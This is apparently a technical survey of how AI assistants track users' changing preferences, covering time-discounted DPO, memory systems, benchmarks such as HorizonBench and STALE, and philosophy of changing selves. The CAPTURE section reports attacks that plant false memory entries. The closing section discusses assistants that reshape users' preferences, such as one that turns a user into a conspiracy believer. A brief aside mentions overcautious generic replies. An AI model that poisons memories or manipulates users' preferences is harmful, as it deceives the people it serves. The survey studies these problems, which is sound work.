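*LATTE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the order of events matters. Its method predicts how a person will write their next product review, and is scored on how much the predicted wording overlaps with the actual review. Using only the person's latest state scored 0.222, averaging their past states scored 0.240, and a small neural network that read the same states in order scored 0.259. The latest state alone was too noisy, as the trade-off between lag and noise would suggest. The task mixes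 writing style with preference, so some of the improvement may come from predicting style.

### Comparisons that count for less as they age

Developers of language models have the same problem when they collect people's comparisons over months or years. Many now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model without a separate reward model, making the answers people chose more likely and the answers they rejected less likely. Standard DPO gives a two-year-old comparison the same weight as one from yesterday, so a real change of preference looks like annotators contradicting themselves.

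Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, introduced non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which discounts each comparison by its age. Training minimises this sum over all comparisons:

− γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(h)

T is the present, t is the time of the comparison, and σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)). The quantity h measures how far training has raised the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a comparison from the previous time step has full weight, one from 15 steps ago has about half, and one from 100 steps ago has less than 1%.

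The method needs a date on every comparison and some data from every period. The theory also assumes a known limit on total drift, which it uses to set γ. Under these assumptions, the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. Comparable bounds for fixed preferences shrink with the square root, so halving them takes four times as much.

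Son and colleagues created drift artificially and tested the method on Llama 2, a 2023 language model with seven billion parameters. In one experiment, one automatic judge labelled the earlier comparisons and another labelled the later ones. When the judges disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, NS-DPO predicted the new judge's choices up to 20 percentage points more accurately than standard DPO. In another experiment, opinions moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final choices correctly, compared with about 55% for standard methods. When preferences did not change, NS-DPO matched DPO. The simpler approach of adding the date to each prompt barely helped.

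These tests somewhat favoured NS-DPO. In the experiments that switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the true date of the switch, which a developer would not normally know. The method also can't distinguish a change in people's preferences from a change of annotators. If a company hires its first annotators in Ohio and its later ones in Kenya, discounting will favour the Kenyan answers even if nobody has changed their mind.

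Later work varies the speed of forgetting. *Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) weights a conversational turn from n turns ago by e^(−n/τ), and makes τ smaller when the user's latest message resembles an earlier one. With τ at 8, a turn from eight turns ago keeps 37% of its weight, and with τ at 2 it keeps 2%. The reasoning is that close resemblance often signals a correction, since "I don't love jazz" shares most of its words with "I love jazz". But a user who repeats "I love jazz" also produces a close resemblance, which speeds up forgetting even though the preference hasn't changed. Liao calls resemblance an imperfect proxy. Safety instructions at the start of the conversation are exempt from the decay.

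Some newer training methods try to preserve old preferences while the model learns new ones. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, argues that the main difficulty in doing this is conflict between preferences rather than forgetting. Even if a model remembers both an old preference and a new one, someone still has to decide which should apply.

### Written memories that a language model revises

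An assistant can also store preferences as sentences, such as "prefers energy-efficient appliances", and have a language model revise them. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the basic cycle, in which the assistant reads its notes, acts, receives feedback, and then adds a new preference or corrects an outdated one. Users can read these notes, and the assistant can change one without changing the others.

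However, notes have no built-in measure of uncertainty, so a single sentence can overwrite months of evidence. Suppose an engineer's assistant has recorded that she likes detailed explanations, then reads a sentence saying she wants short summaries with no code. She may have become a manager, she may want short summaries only in meetings, or she may have been joking after a long answer. The sentence may also have come from a document somebody else wrote.

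*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) is a system built to separate these cases. It keeps notes on lasting values, preferences tied to a context, and passing goals in three layers of memory. Before a learned adjustment, a note left unconfirmed for a week keeps 93% of its strength in the lasting layer, 50% in the contextual layer and 3% in the passing layer. When a new statement contradicts a note, CAPTURE can keep the old note, replace it, limit it to one context, store the statement as a separate preference, hold the statement back until something confirms it, or ask the user.

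The paper also proves a limit for any simpler rule that uses only the time since the user last confirmed a preference and the source of the new statement. The share of false entries the rule accepts plus the share of genuine changes it rejects must be at least 1 − δ, where δ measures how well those two clues can distinguish genuine changes from the best imitation. If δ is 0.3, a rule that rejects only 10% of genuine changes must accept at least 60% of the best-imitated false entries. Asking the user avoids this limit because it adds new information.

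Hossain and colleagues compared CAPTURE with other memory systems on 480 artificial conversations. In the table, the win rate is how often an automatic judge chose a system's replies over those of an assistant with no memory.

| System | Genuine changes followed | Harmless remarks wrongly stored | Planted entries that took effect | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours recent statements | 85.7% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 63.8% |
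| Trusts only the user's own messages | 74.1% | 19.6% | 20.0% | 61.5% |
| Ordinary neural network trained on the same labels | 82.1% | 12.4% | 15.9% | 69.3% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% | 11.5% | 71.5% |

The ordinary network, which has no layers, does nearly as well, so most of the improvement in win rate comes from training on examples labelled by cause. The layers help most when a preference depends on context. In those cases, CAPTURE correctly limited the note to one context 71% of the time, compared with 4% for a system that replaces any contradicted note.

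The protection against false entries is weaker than it appears in the table. When attackers adapted to CAPTURE, their success rate rose to 24.7%, about the same as for the system that relies only on the user's own messages (22.1%). Hossain and colleagues also replayed the histories of 40 real people who had used an assistant for two to three weeks, and CAPTURE kept most of its advantage over the replace-everything system. But whenever CAPTURE asked a question in the replay, it received the correct answer from stored labels, and real users answer less reliably.

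### When the person is still learning

A person's choices can also change because they are finding out what they like. Someone who orders a different coffee every day for a week may have had the same tastes throughout. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this situation. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options, each with a fixed average reward that the player doesn't know at first. In the assistive version, the person proposes an option, the assistant carries it out or substitutes another, and the person experiences the result. The assistant sees what the person proposes but not how much they enjoy the result.

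Suppose Alice knows that her usual sandwich bar is worth 6 out of 10. A new noodle bar would be worth 8 to her on average, but she gets a bad bowl on her first visit and scores it 4. If she always goes where her average has been better, she will never return. An assistant that assumes she already knows her own tastes will book the place she proposes most often, so it will keep sending her to the sandwich bar. Chan and colleagues prove that a person and an assistant like these can get permanently stuck on the worse option. If Alice did know her tastes and only occasionally chose the wrong place, the same assistant would make a limited number of mistakes in total.

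The assistant can fix this by sending Alice to each place occasionally, and less often over time. Chan and colleagues show that this leads to the best option in the long run, as long as the person chooses whatever has the best record more often than anything else. They also found that people who learn well alone are not always the easiest to help. Someone who repeats a choice after a good experience and switches after a bad one learns poorly alone, but each choice reveals how the last one went, so an assistant that accounts for this habit can do as well as the best possible learner.

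The bandit model stops fitting when the averages change. If Alice stops liking noodles, the record of her old visits becomes misleading, and an assistant that experiments less every month will take longer and longer to notice such changes. The model also stops fitting when trying something changes how much the person likes it, because in the model an experiment gives Alice information but can't change her tastes. The coffee drinker who gave up sugar, for example, came to enjoy coffee without it.

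*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) relaxes part of this by letting the person's preference change every round. But the whole sequence of preferences must be fixed before the interaction begins, so the assistant cannot affect it. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally without that restriction. The dynamic reward MDP of Carroll and colleagues can at least describe cases in which the assistant changes the preference.

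### The identification problem

All these methods infer a preference from behaviour, but behaviour also depends on beliefs, circumstances and mistakes. When different explanations predict exactly the same data, researchers call this an identification problem.

Suppose Alice chooses between a salad and a burger every day, and the advantage of the salad is h × p − c, where h is how much she values feeling well in the afternoon, p is how likely she thinks a salad is to make her feel that way, and c is the extra trouble of getting one. In spring h is 4, p is 0.75 and c is 2, so the advantage is 1. Under the choice rule from the first section, with β set to 1, she picks the salad 73% of the time. By autumn she picks it 27% of the time.

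| Explanation | What changed | Chance of salad in autumn | Chance if free delivery makes c zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| New preference | h fell to 1.33 | 27% | 73% |
| New belief | p fell to 0.25 | 27% | 73% |
| New circumstance | The salad bar moved, and c rose to 4 | 27% | 95% |
| Error | A new menu layout makes her tap the wrong item (β = −1) | 27% | 5% |

If the assistant observed a thousand more lunches, it could measure the 27% more precisely, but all four explanations would still fit equally well. It could instead arrange free delivery. Alice's response would distinguish a new circumstance or an error from a new preference or belief, but it wouldn't show whether her preference or her belief had changed. To distinguish those, the assistant could show her good evidence that salads do help. If her belief has changed, she should go back to choosing salad 73% of the time, and if her preference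 has changed, she should stay at 27%. Several things can also change at once, as *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) notes of deployed systems in general, and then the assistant would need more experiments.

These experiments work only because the example assumes that the formula is right and that delivery affects only c. The difficulty is greater still because preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data does not rule out absurd ones, such as the idea that Alice consistently acts against her own preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute this 2018 result to Armstrong and Mindermann.

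Other kinds of data solve parts of the problem. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that choices between pairs are not enough to adapt a reward model to new preferences, and that response times supply the missing information about how strong a preference is. But knowing this strength would not distinguish the first three explanations for Alice's lunches, because she prefers the burger by the same amount in each.

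Comparing a person with others in the same situation can reveal a change of circumstance. If all of the salad bar's customers started coming less often when it moved, a change in Alice's tastes probably isn't why she did too. LATTE makes this kind of comparison by subtracting what similar reviewers wrote about the same product. Without that step, its overlap score for book reviews fell from 0.265 to 0.226. But the subtraction also removes any real change that everyone shares, such as a general loss of interest in salad.

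Confusing these causes leads to the wrong response. Liao gives the example of a user who says "I love spicy food" and, ten turns later, "I have a stomach ache", and wants the model to override the earlier statement. That is right for tonight's dinner, but the user probably still loves spicy food, and an assistant that deletes the earlier statement will keep suggesting plain rice after the stomach ache has gone. It would do better to store the reason along with the change. If it records "no spicy food while her stomach hurts" rather than "doesn't like spicy food", it can drop the restriction when she recovers instead of keeping it until something contradicts it.

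## Testing whether AI assistants notice that a preference has changed

A user tells her assistant that she likes to discuss philosophical questions in the Socratic style, where the assistant asks her a series of questions. Later she becomes a chief executive and mentions the new job in passing. She now wants direct advice but doesn't say so. When she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the assistant still responds with questions.

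Li and colleagues use this example to introduce HorizonBench, the test of AI models for which they ran their survey on life events. In the example, the assistant remembers what the user said but has not worked out that it no longer holds, which is an update failure. If it had forgotten the Socratic discussions, that would be a recall failure. Better memory fixes recall failures but may make update failures worse, because the assistant retrieves the outdated statement more reliably.

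### Designing a test that separates the two

Counting correct answers can't separate the two failures, since both produce a wrong answer. Ordinary chat logs don't help much either, because they rarely show when a preference changed or what it changed to. Li and colleagues therefore use a program that first sets what a simulated user prefers throughout a six-month period and which life events change those preferences. Language models then write conversations to match. The user mentions each event without stating the new preference, but sometimes expresses it in later conversations.

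HorizonBench has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. For each question, the model picks from five replies that all suit the situation but reflect different preferences. In one example, a restaurant owner who is nervous about a radio debate asks for a confidence boost. In September she liked stories, but events since then have led her to prefer step-by-step plans. The correct reply gives her three steps for the next day. In the outdated reply, the assistant asks her to picture a lone advocate walking to City Hall at dawn.

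If a model's mistakes fell evenly on the four wrong replies, the outdated one would attract 25% of them. A larger share suggests that the model is following the old preference, but it doesn't explain how the model missed the change. The histories average 163,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model may have overlooked the conversation about the new job, or it may have read it and drawn no conclusion. To find out, a tester can ask the same question with different evidence:

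1. The full history.
2. Only the conversations that bear on the preference. If accuracy rises, the model was having trouble finding them.
3. Those conversations plus one sentence in which the user states the new preference. If accuracy rises now, the model was having trouble inferring the change.
4. Those conversations plus an irrelevant sentence, in case any extra sentence has the same effect.

### What HorizonBench found

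Li and colleagues gave 25 models the full histories. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Every model chose the outdated reply in more than a quarter of its wrong answers (29.2% on average) and did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

In a separate check, two newer models answered 200 questions about changed preferences with different amounts of evidence.

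| Evidence | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Giving the models only the relevant conversations helped neither, so finding those conversations was not the main obstacle. In this condition, GPT-6 Astra chose the outdated reply 38% of the time, more often than the correct one. Adding a sentence that stated the change raised its accuracy by 22 points and Gemini 4's by 11. The result for Gemini 4 is less clear, because the 95% confidence interval for its gain runs from 3 to 19 points and an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox also raised its accuracy by 4.6 points. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy stayed about the same with the irrelevant sentence.

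GPT-6 Astra still got half of the questions wrong after the user had stated the new preference. When given a single reply in isolation, it named the intended preference 82% of the time, so some of these errors look like failures to use a preference it had just been given.

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied such failures in conversations where users announce their changes. In one, the user says that they now prefer to learn by reading, and later remarks that "visual" was an earlier choice that is no longer current. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still answered "visual". When the model made mistakes like this, a simple classifier that read its internal state gave the current preference an average probability of 85%, so the model had kept the new information.

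Larger models make the same kind of mistake when the record is complicated enough. Guo and colleagues gave two of them logs of 2,048 warehouse or software operations and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 9 times out of 40 and Claude Opus 4.8 was right 18 times. Both were right all 40 times when they saw a summary of the current state instead of the log. These logs are very different from a conversation about someone's tastes, but the result suggests that an assistant should keep an up-to-date summary as well as the history.

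### Why retrieval and memory tools did not help

Many assistants use retrieval, which searches the user's history for passages that resemble the question and shows the model only those. Retrieval lowered accuracy for all five models that Li and colleagues tried it on. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% with the full history to 42.2% with a keyword search, and to about 40% with searches that match by meaning.

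Evidence of a change is hard to find by keyword search because it often doesn't resemble the question. A question about being respected or liked has more in common with the earlier philosophical discussions than with a message about a new job. The keyword search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%.

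Memory tools write notes as conversations arrive, so they have to recognise a change before anyone asks about it. With one such tool, Mem0, GPT-4.1 scored 19.9%, against 19.3% with the full history. Li and colleagues also told GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 to write their own notes and record any changed preferences. Using these notes, the models scored 21.5% and 42.0% respectively, worse than when they read the conversations directly. A model that fails to infer the new preference when it reads about the promotion can't record it.

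Checking a reply before sending it may help more. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) adapted HorizonBench so that models wrote their own replies, and added a step that audits each draft. The audit raised the share of replies that fitted the current preference from 31% to 46%. However, the stored memory in this test already contained the change, and an audit that did not track changes reached 42%.

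### Limits of the HorizonBench results

The 25 models scored an average of 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones. This gap is small compared with the overall failure rate, so most of their mistakes had a cause other than the change in preference. A tester would need roughly 4,000 questions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this small in a single model.

The scores are also low partly because of how Li and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without the history, and 9.4% of candidates passed. This filter removes questions that a model could answer with general good sense, but it also tends to select questions with a tempting wrong answer, which is how a model can do worse than guessing. With a looser filter, average accuracy was about 12 points higher. The 52.8% figure is therefore useful for comparing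 models, but not for estimating how often a real assistant gets its user's preferences right.

The tendency to choose outdated replies depends heavily on which model wrote the conversations. The outdated reply accounted for 38.2% of mistakes when OpenAI's o3 wrote the conversations, but only 25.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, which is about what we would expect if mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong replies. But the share was 54.3% with the looser filter, and 47.7% when the user had expressed the preference within the previous two weeks. The strict filter may hide the tendency by keeping questions where models are especially likely to choose some other wrong reply.

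Multiple choice may also hide a model's reliance on old preferences. Guo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B another test of changed preferences in two formats, and its accuracy was nearly the same in both. But the old preference accounted for 82% of its mistakes when it wrote its own answers, and only 29% when it chose from a list. Multiple choice can also make a model look less able than it is. *Memory Tax* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Luna's low score on a different personalisation test to a tendency to choose generic replies, which seems to come partly from caution about stereotypes and health information.

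People did not always agree with the official answers. For 60 questions, three annotators read the earlier preference and the user's messages about the life event, then picked the new preference from five options. The majority agreed with the official answer on 86.7% of questions, and all three did on 70%. Some disagreement is unsurprising because a language model decided what each event would change. A new chief executive, for example, might want direct advice or might value a patient questioner more than ever. On the 42 questions where all three annotators agreed with the official answer, Gemini 4 scored 76.2% with the full history and GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3%. Disputed answers could therefore explain some of Gemini 4's mistakes but few of GPT-6 Astra's.

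Another limit is that the users are simulated. Hossain and colleagues found that their memory system's advantage shrank when they moved from their own simulated users to HorizonBench, and shrank again when they used real people's histories. In the survey by Li and colleagues, only a minority of events were followed by large shifts, so an assistant that assumed every promotion had changed its user's tastes would usually be wrong. Asking the new chief executive whether she wants a recommendation or a discussion would often be better, but HorizonBench doesn't offer that reply.

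### Recognising a change and acting on it

An assistant can detect that something has changed and still act as if it hadn't. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies that an earlier memory is out of date. For example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions a broken leg. The tester then gives the model three separate requests. One asks whether the user still cycles to work, another asks for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and the last asks for a commute plan for the week.

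Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55.2% overall. Its score varied widely with the type of request and with how directly the remark related to the old memory. A user who lived in Seattle and is now setting up utilities in Portland has given direct evidence of a move. The broken leg is indirect evidence, because the model has to connect an injury with a commute.

| Request | Direct evidence | Indirect evidence |
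|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old memory still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes that it still holds | 30% | 14% |
| Needs the new situation but doesn't mention it | 71% | 55% |

The low scores in the middle row are a little hard to interpret, because a real user who asks for a bicycle maintenance plan may be cycling again. But the other two rows alone show that a tester can't rely on asking a model what has changed, because a model that answers correctly may still plan a week of cycling.

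Chao and colleagues also traced why a memory tool called LightMem failed. For requests that assumed the old situation, LightMem retrieved the new information 77.5% of the time, but the reply was wrong in 99% of those cases. When new information arrived, the tool often had the related old memory available but marked only 3.3% of those memories for updating. As soon as new information arrives, the paper's prototype decides whether each old memory is still usable. It raised the overall score of GPT-4o-mini, an older model, from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the improvement came on the first two types of request. On the last type it scored 32% and 43%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

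STALE covers changes in circumstances as well as preferences. An assistant that deleted the user's liking for cycling would be making a mistake but would still pass the test, as with the stomach ache and the spicy food.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on tasks such as ordering deliveries and booking travel. The benchmark has 56 simulated users with more than 2,000 preferences, some of which appear, lapse or change between tasks. The assistant has to infer these preferences from past chats, orders and searches. *HabitusMem* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a memory system, reports that it contains 771 subtasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing a task about 50% of the time on average, but it succeeded in all four attempts on only 34% of tasks.

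Memory tools usually lowered the stronger models' scores here as well. Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 45% with notes it managed itself and 43% with retrieval. Some weaker models improved, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which rose from 14% to 23% with its own notes. Even when Chen and colleagues gave the models the user's true preferences, the Claude models averaged only 51% and the DeepSeek models 53%. A low score on VitaBench is therefore weak evidence that an assistant failed to notice a change.

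### Tests built on real people's records

*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots and scores four steps separately: extracting memories, updating them, retrieving them and using them. GPT-5.2 had the best updating score, 0.779, where 1 means the model's list of memories perfectly matches the correct list. In retrieval, the best model picked the right memory from about a thousand candidates 95% of the time.

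The updating and retrieval scores measure different things, so updating may not be as much harder than retrieval as it looks. Two human annotators who did the updating task independently matched each other at only 0.844, and the best model scored not far below that. The updates are also less realistic than the original conversations, because GPT-5.2 generated the dialogue that contains them and people then checked it. This may have given GPT-5.2 an advantage on the test.

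*JARVIS-Bench* (2026) tests more recent models on records of real users' daily lives. It measures whether models can work out preferences that users never stated, so changes are only part of what it covers. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.0% with the full record, 73.2% with an ideal memory and 35.0% without any memory. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 52.7%, 69.5% and 36.6% respectively. Even these models scored much lower when they had to find the relevant preferences in a long record themselves.

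### What to measure before release

A tester should run the complete assistant, with its memory tool switched on, on the tasks it will actually do. The most useful measurements are these:

- **Where it fails.** Ask each question with the full history, with only the relevant conversations, and with the change stated. Add the irrelevant sentence as a control.
- **Which preference it follows.** Let the assistant write its own replies and carry out tasks. Record whether each mistake follows the old preference, someone else's preference or none at all.
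- **False updates.** Include life events that changed nothing, passing states such as a stomach ache, and jokes. An assistant that changes its notes after every remark could do well on a test that contains only real changes.
- **When to set a preference aside.** A user who loves spicy food may be cooking for a friend who hates it. *PairPref* (2026) gave eight models pairs of requests, one where a user's preference applied and one where it didn't. The models applied it to both in 71–92% of pairs.
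- **Whether it asks.** Give credit for a question when the evidence is unclear, and count unnecessary questions as a cost. The Claude models in VitaBench averaged 46% on ordinary personalised tasks, but only 27% on tasks where they had to ask the user or look up something missing.
- **Consistency.** Run each task several times and report how often every attempt succeeds, as well as the average.

The correct answers should come from real users where possible, and some questions should be repeated to measure how inconsistent users ordinarily are. If a user's answers to the repeated questions agree only 85% of the time, an assistant that matches 80% of the user's answers is close to the limit of what the test can measure.

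## Deciding which of a person's preferences over time should count

On Sunday, Alice tells her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food. On Thursday evening, she tells it to forget that and order a burger and fries. Suppose the assistant has made none of the mistakes covered so far. It remembers Sunday's instruction, knows that Thursday's request is sincere, and correctly predicts that Alice will regret the burger on Friday, but it still has to decide whether to place the order.

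The assistant could always follow Alice's latest request, which respects her freedom to change her mind. But then she could never use it to help her resist temptation, which is what she asked for on Sunday. If it always followed her earliest request, she could never cancel a bad instruction.

### Desires that have passed

Derek Parfit asked in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) whether a desire someone no longer has can give them a reason to act. Often it can't, because the desire was conditional on its own persistence. Someone who plans in the morning to swim in the evening usually wants to swim only if she still feels like it then. If she no longer does, staying home would not frustrate her earlier desire.

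Some desires are not conditional in this way. Parfit imagined a man who, when he was young, wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. He has since lost the desire, though he thinks no less of poetry. Does he have any reason to write poems now?

Parfit used cases like this against the theory that a rational person gives equal weight to every part of their life. If the timing of a desire makes no difference, past desires should count as much as future ones, which few people believe. Anyone who dismisses past desires because they are past accepts that timing matters. Some philosophers do count past desires, including Bricker (1980), who in *Prudence* describes a most prudent life as one in which the person always acted so as to best satisfy past, present and future desires together.

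Alice's instruction on Sunday was unconditional. An instruction to refuse her later requests is pointless unless it still applies when she wants something else, so the assistant can't treat it as lapsed.

It also matters whether Alice has changed her mind about the diet or is just hungry. If her doctor has told her that the diet does nothing for her condition, the reason for Sunday's instruction is gone, and she would presumably not have given it had she known. If she still believes in the diet and is just hungry, the instruction counts as much as it did before. The case is harder if she still cares about her health but has decided that she was being too strict, because she may be right or may be rationalising her wish for a burger.

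### A weighted sum over selves

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) proposes a way to give some weight to a person's values from every period of their life. In a later blog post, *Choosing for changing selves I*, Pettigrew explains that the book followed a long time spent deciding whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He concluded that he should treat himself as a group of selves with different values, rather than as one person.

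The group's value for an outcome is a weighted sum of what the selves think of it:

G = w₁ × U(past) + w₂ × U(present) + w₃ × U(future)

The weights add up to 1. For each option, the person multiplies each possible outcome's G by its probability, using their present beliefs, and adds up the results. They then pick the option with the highest total.

Suppose that ordering the burger, compared with refusing, is worth −10 to Sunday's Alice, +6 to Thursday's Alice and −4 to Friday's Alice. These numbers and the weights are invented.

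| | Sunday | Thursday | Friday | Weighted sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of ordering | −10 | +6 | −4 | | |
| One set of weights | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | Refuse |
| Another set | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +1.4 | Comply |

Moving a tenth of the total weight from Sunday to Thursday reverses the decision, and neither set of weights looks unreasonable. Pettigrew recognises this difficulty, and the University of Bristol's project description says that most of the work in the book goes into how to assign the weights.

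One fair reply is that nobody can avoid choosing weights, since even an assistant that always follows the latest request uses weights of 0, 1 and 0, which someone had to choose. But this doesn't help anyone find the right weights. Asking Alice to set them doesn't settle the matter either, since she would probably favour Sunday if asked on Sunday and Thursday if asked on Thursday.

Averaging is also harder to justify for preferences than for climate scientists' judgements about future sea levels, the comparison the project description uses. Those scientists are all estimating one quantity, so averaging tends to cancel their errors. Alice's three selves may all be right about what they want, in which case there is no error to cancel.

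Another objection is that the assistant's choices can affect which future self Alice becomes. Suppose an assistant that readily orders burgers would gradually produce an Alice who no longer worries about her health and values Friday's burger at +4. With the first set of weights, the sum becomes −2 + 3 + 1.2, or +2.2, so the assistant should comply. But it would have raised the total by changing Alice rather than by serving her better. A designer could give less weight to selves that the assistant has helped to create, but would then need to say which kinds of influence justify the lower weight.

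### Comparing values across selves

When we use the weighted sum, we assume that −10 on Sunday and +6 on Thursday are in the same units. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, explains why this is a strong assumption. Utilities, the numbers that represent how much someone values outcomes, lie on an interval scale, which has no natural zero or unit, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. To convert between two such scales, we need two fixed points that appear on both, such as the freezing and boiling points of water for temperature.

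Suppose Sunday's Alice scores an ordinary day at 0 and a day of stomach flu at −40, while Thursday's Alice scores them at 0 and −20. If the flu is equally bad for both, Sunday's units are half the size of Thursday's, so the −10 from Sunday's Alice becomes −5 in Thursday's units. With the first set of weights, the sum is now −1 + 3 − 1.2 = +0.8, so the assistant should order the burger after all.

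That condition may not hold, because the flu may really have seemed worse to Alice on Sunday, when she was thinking about her health. Villiger doubts that suitable fixed points exist for comparisons between different people. They may be easier to find within one person over four days than between strangers, but the assistant can't check them by asking Alice, because her answers come in the units it is trying to convert.

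Another approach is to score each self's worst outcome as 0 and its best as 1. This removes the arbitrary units, but it gives a self that hardly cares which option is chosen as much influence as one that cares a great deal.

A person's selves at different times could also exaggerate their preferences. If Alice knows how the assistant will use her answers, she can report −100 on Sunday to protect her diet, then +200 on Thursday to get her burger. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that it has no limit, since each self can always report a more extreme number than the other.

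### Choices that change the chooser

Alice has eaten burgers before, so she knows roughly what she is choosing. Suppose instead that her doctor offers her an operation that would permanently shrink her stomach, and she asks the assistant whether to have it.

Standard decision theory has a rule for such questions. As *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) sets it out, the value of an act A is

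V(A) = Σ p(S) × U(A, S)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world S, p(S) is how likely the person thinks each one is, and U(A, S) is how much they would value doing A in that state. Choosing an act with less than the highest value is irrational if some act does have the highest.

Paul argues that someone facing a transformative experience can't fill in this formula. Villiger's survey of the debate, *Transformative Experience* (2024), distinguishes two ways a new experience can transform someone. An epistemic transformation teaches them something they could learn only by having the experience, such as what being a parent is like. A personal transformation changes what they care about. If Alice can't know what life after the operation would be like for her, she has no value to enter for U. If the operation would also change her values, she doesn't know whether to base U on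 her current values or the ones she would have afterward. She can't rationally decline the operation either, because declining also requires a comparison with the value she doesn't know.

The obvious reply is that Alice can ask people who have had the operation. If 60% of patients like her value the result at +8 and 40% at −5, its expected value is 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 5, or +2.8. This calculation treats Alice's ignorance of her future values like any other uncertainty about the world. *A rational route to transformative decisions* (2021) builds on Pettigrew's version of this approach and argues that a person always knows at least the general shape of the possible values, because some facts hold for every kind of experience.

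Paul objects that such a calculation alienates people from their own decisions. The values in it belong to an average patient rather than to Alice, and a list of values can't make her familiar with the person she would become. How much this matters is disputed. People accept averages taken from strangers when they try a new medicine, and few feel alienated by it. But they usually know what they want from the medicine, whereas Alice doesn't know what she would want from her life after the operation.

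Unlike most of this debate, Villiger's 2026 paper focuses on AI. It considers several ways AI might fill the gap and rejects them all. A system could learn from other people's ratings of an outcome, on a scale from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked". But people may understand those words differently, the steps between them may be unequal, and how much someone likes an outcome is only part of its value to them. A system could instead infer preferences from people's choices, but people facing a transformative choice don't know which option is best for them, so their choices don't reveal it.

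The most ambitious proposal that Villiger discusses is a personalised patient preference predictor, which would use someone's emails and social media posts to predict which treatment they would want. Villiger argues that the predictor faces a dilemma. It might find that people who watch many baby videos tend to value parenthood, but that evidence comes from other people. Or it might find that a particular woman usually enjoys whatever she writes about warmly. This pattern is drawn from her own life, but not from being a parent, and if she cannot know the value of parenthood, her warm words about it are poor evidence that she would enjoy it.

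This dilemma shows that the prediction would be indirect, but an indirect prediction can still be useful. Doctors routinely rely on evidence about similar patients. Villiger has a stronger argument that holds even if every prediction is accurate. Suppose the system correctly predicts that Alice would value the operation at −3 by her present standards and at +8 by her later ones. She would still have to decide how much each set of standards should count, which no amount of data about her can determine.

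Villiger also considers a digital twin, a language model trained on someone's personal data and then altered to simulate them after the change. Alice could chat with a version of herself who has had the operation. Villiger doubts that this would be better than talking to a real patient who used to be like her, since the twin has never had an operation. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that AI systems can give people the appearance of a meaningful choice while weakening the abilities they need to make one, and that we should judge the systems by whether they protect those abilities.

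### A model in which the reward function changes

The dynamic reward MDP (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues states the problem in a form that a designer can calculate with. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, and has five parts:

- S, the possible situations in the outside world.
- Θ, the person's possible mental states, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each one is written θ.
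- A, the actions open to the AI system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a in situation s and mental state θ leads to situation s′ and mental state θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that the person, when in mental state θ, would give to taking action a in situation s and ending up in s′.

A person in state θ can evaluate moments when they will be in another state. For example, the model can represent Alice's view on Sunday of what should happen on Thursday, when she will feel differently.

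A policy is a rule for what the system does in every circumstance. For each mental state the person could reach, we can ask which policy would earn the most total reward if the person in that state judged every step. If a policy is best for all these states, the system can follow it. If no policy is, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

The main example is a man, Bob. At each step, the system can either show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, but as a believer he wants it always to show him them, even if he stops believing, so no policy is best by both sets of preferences.

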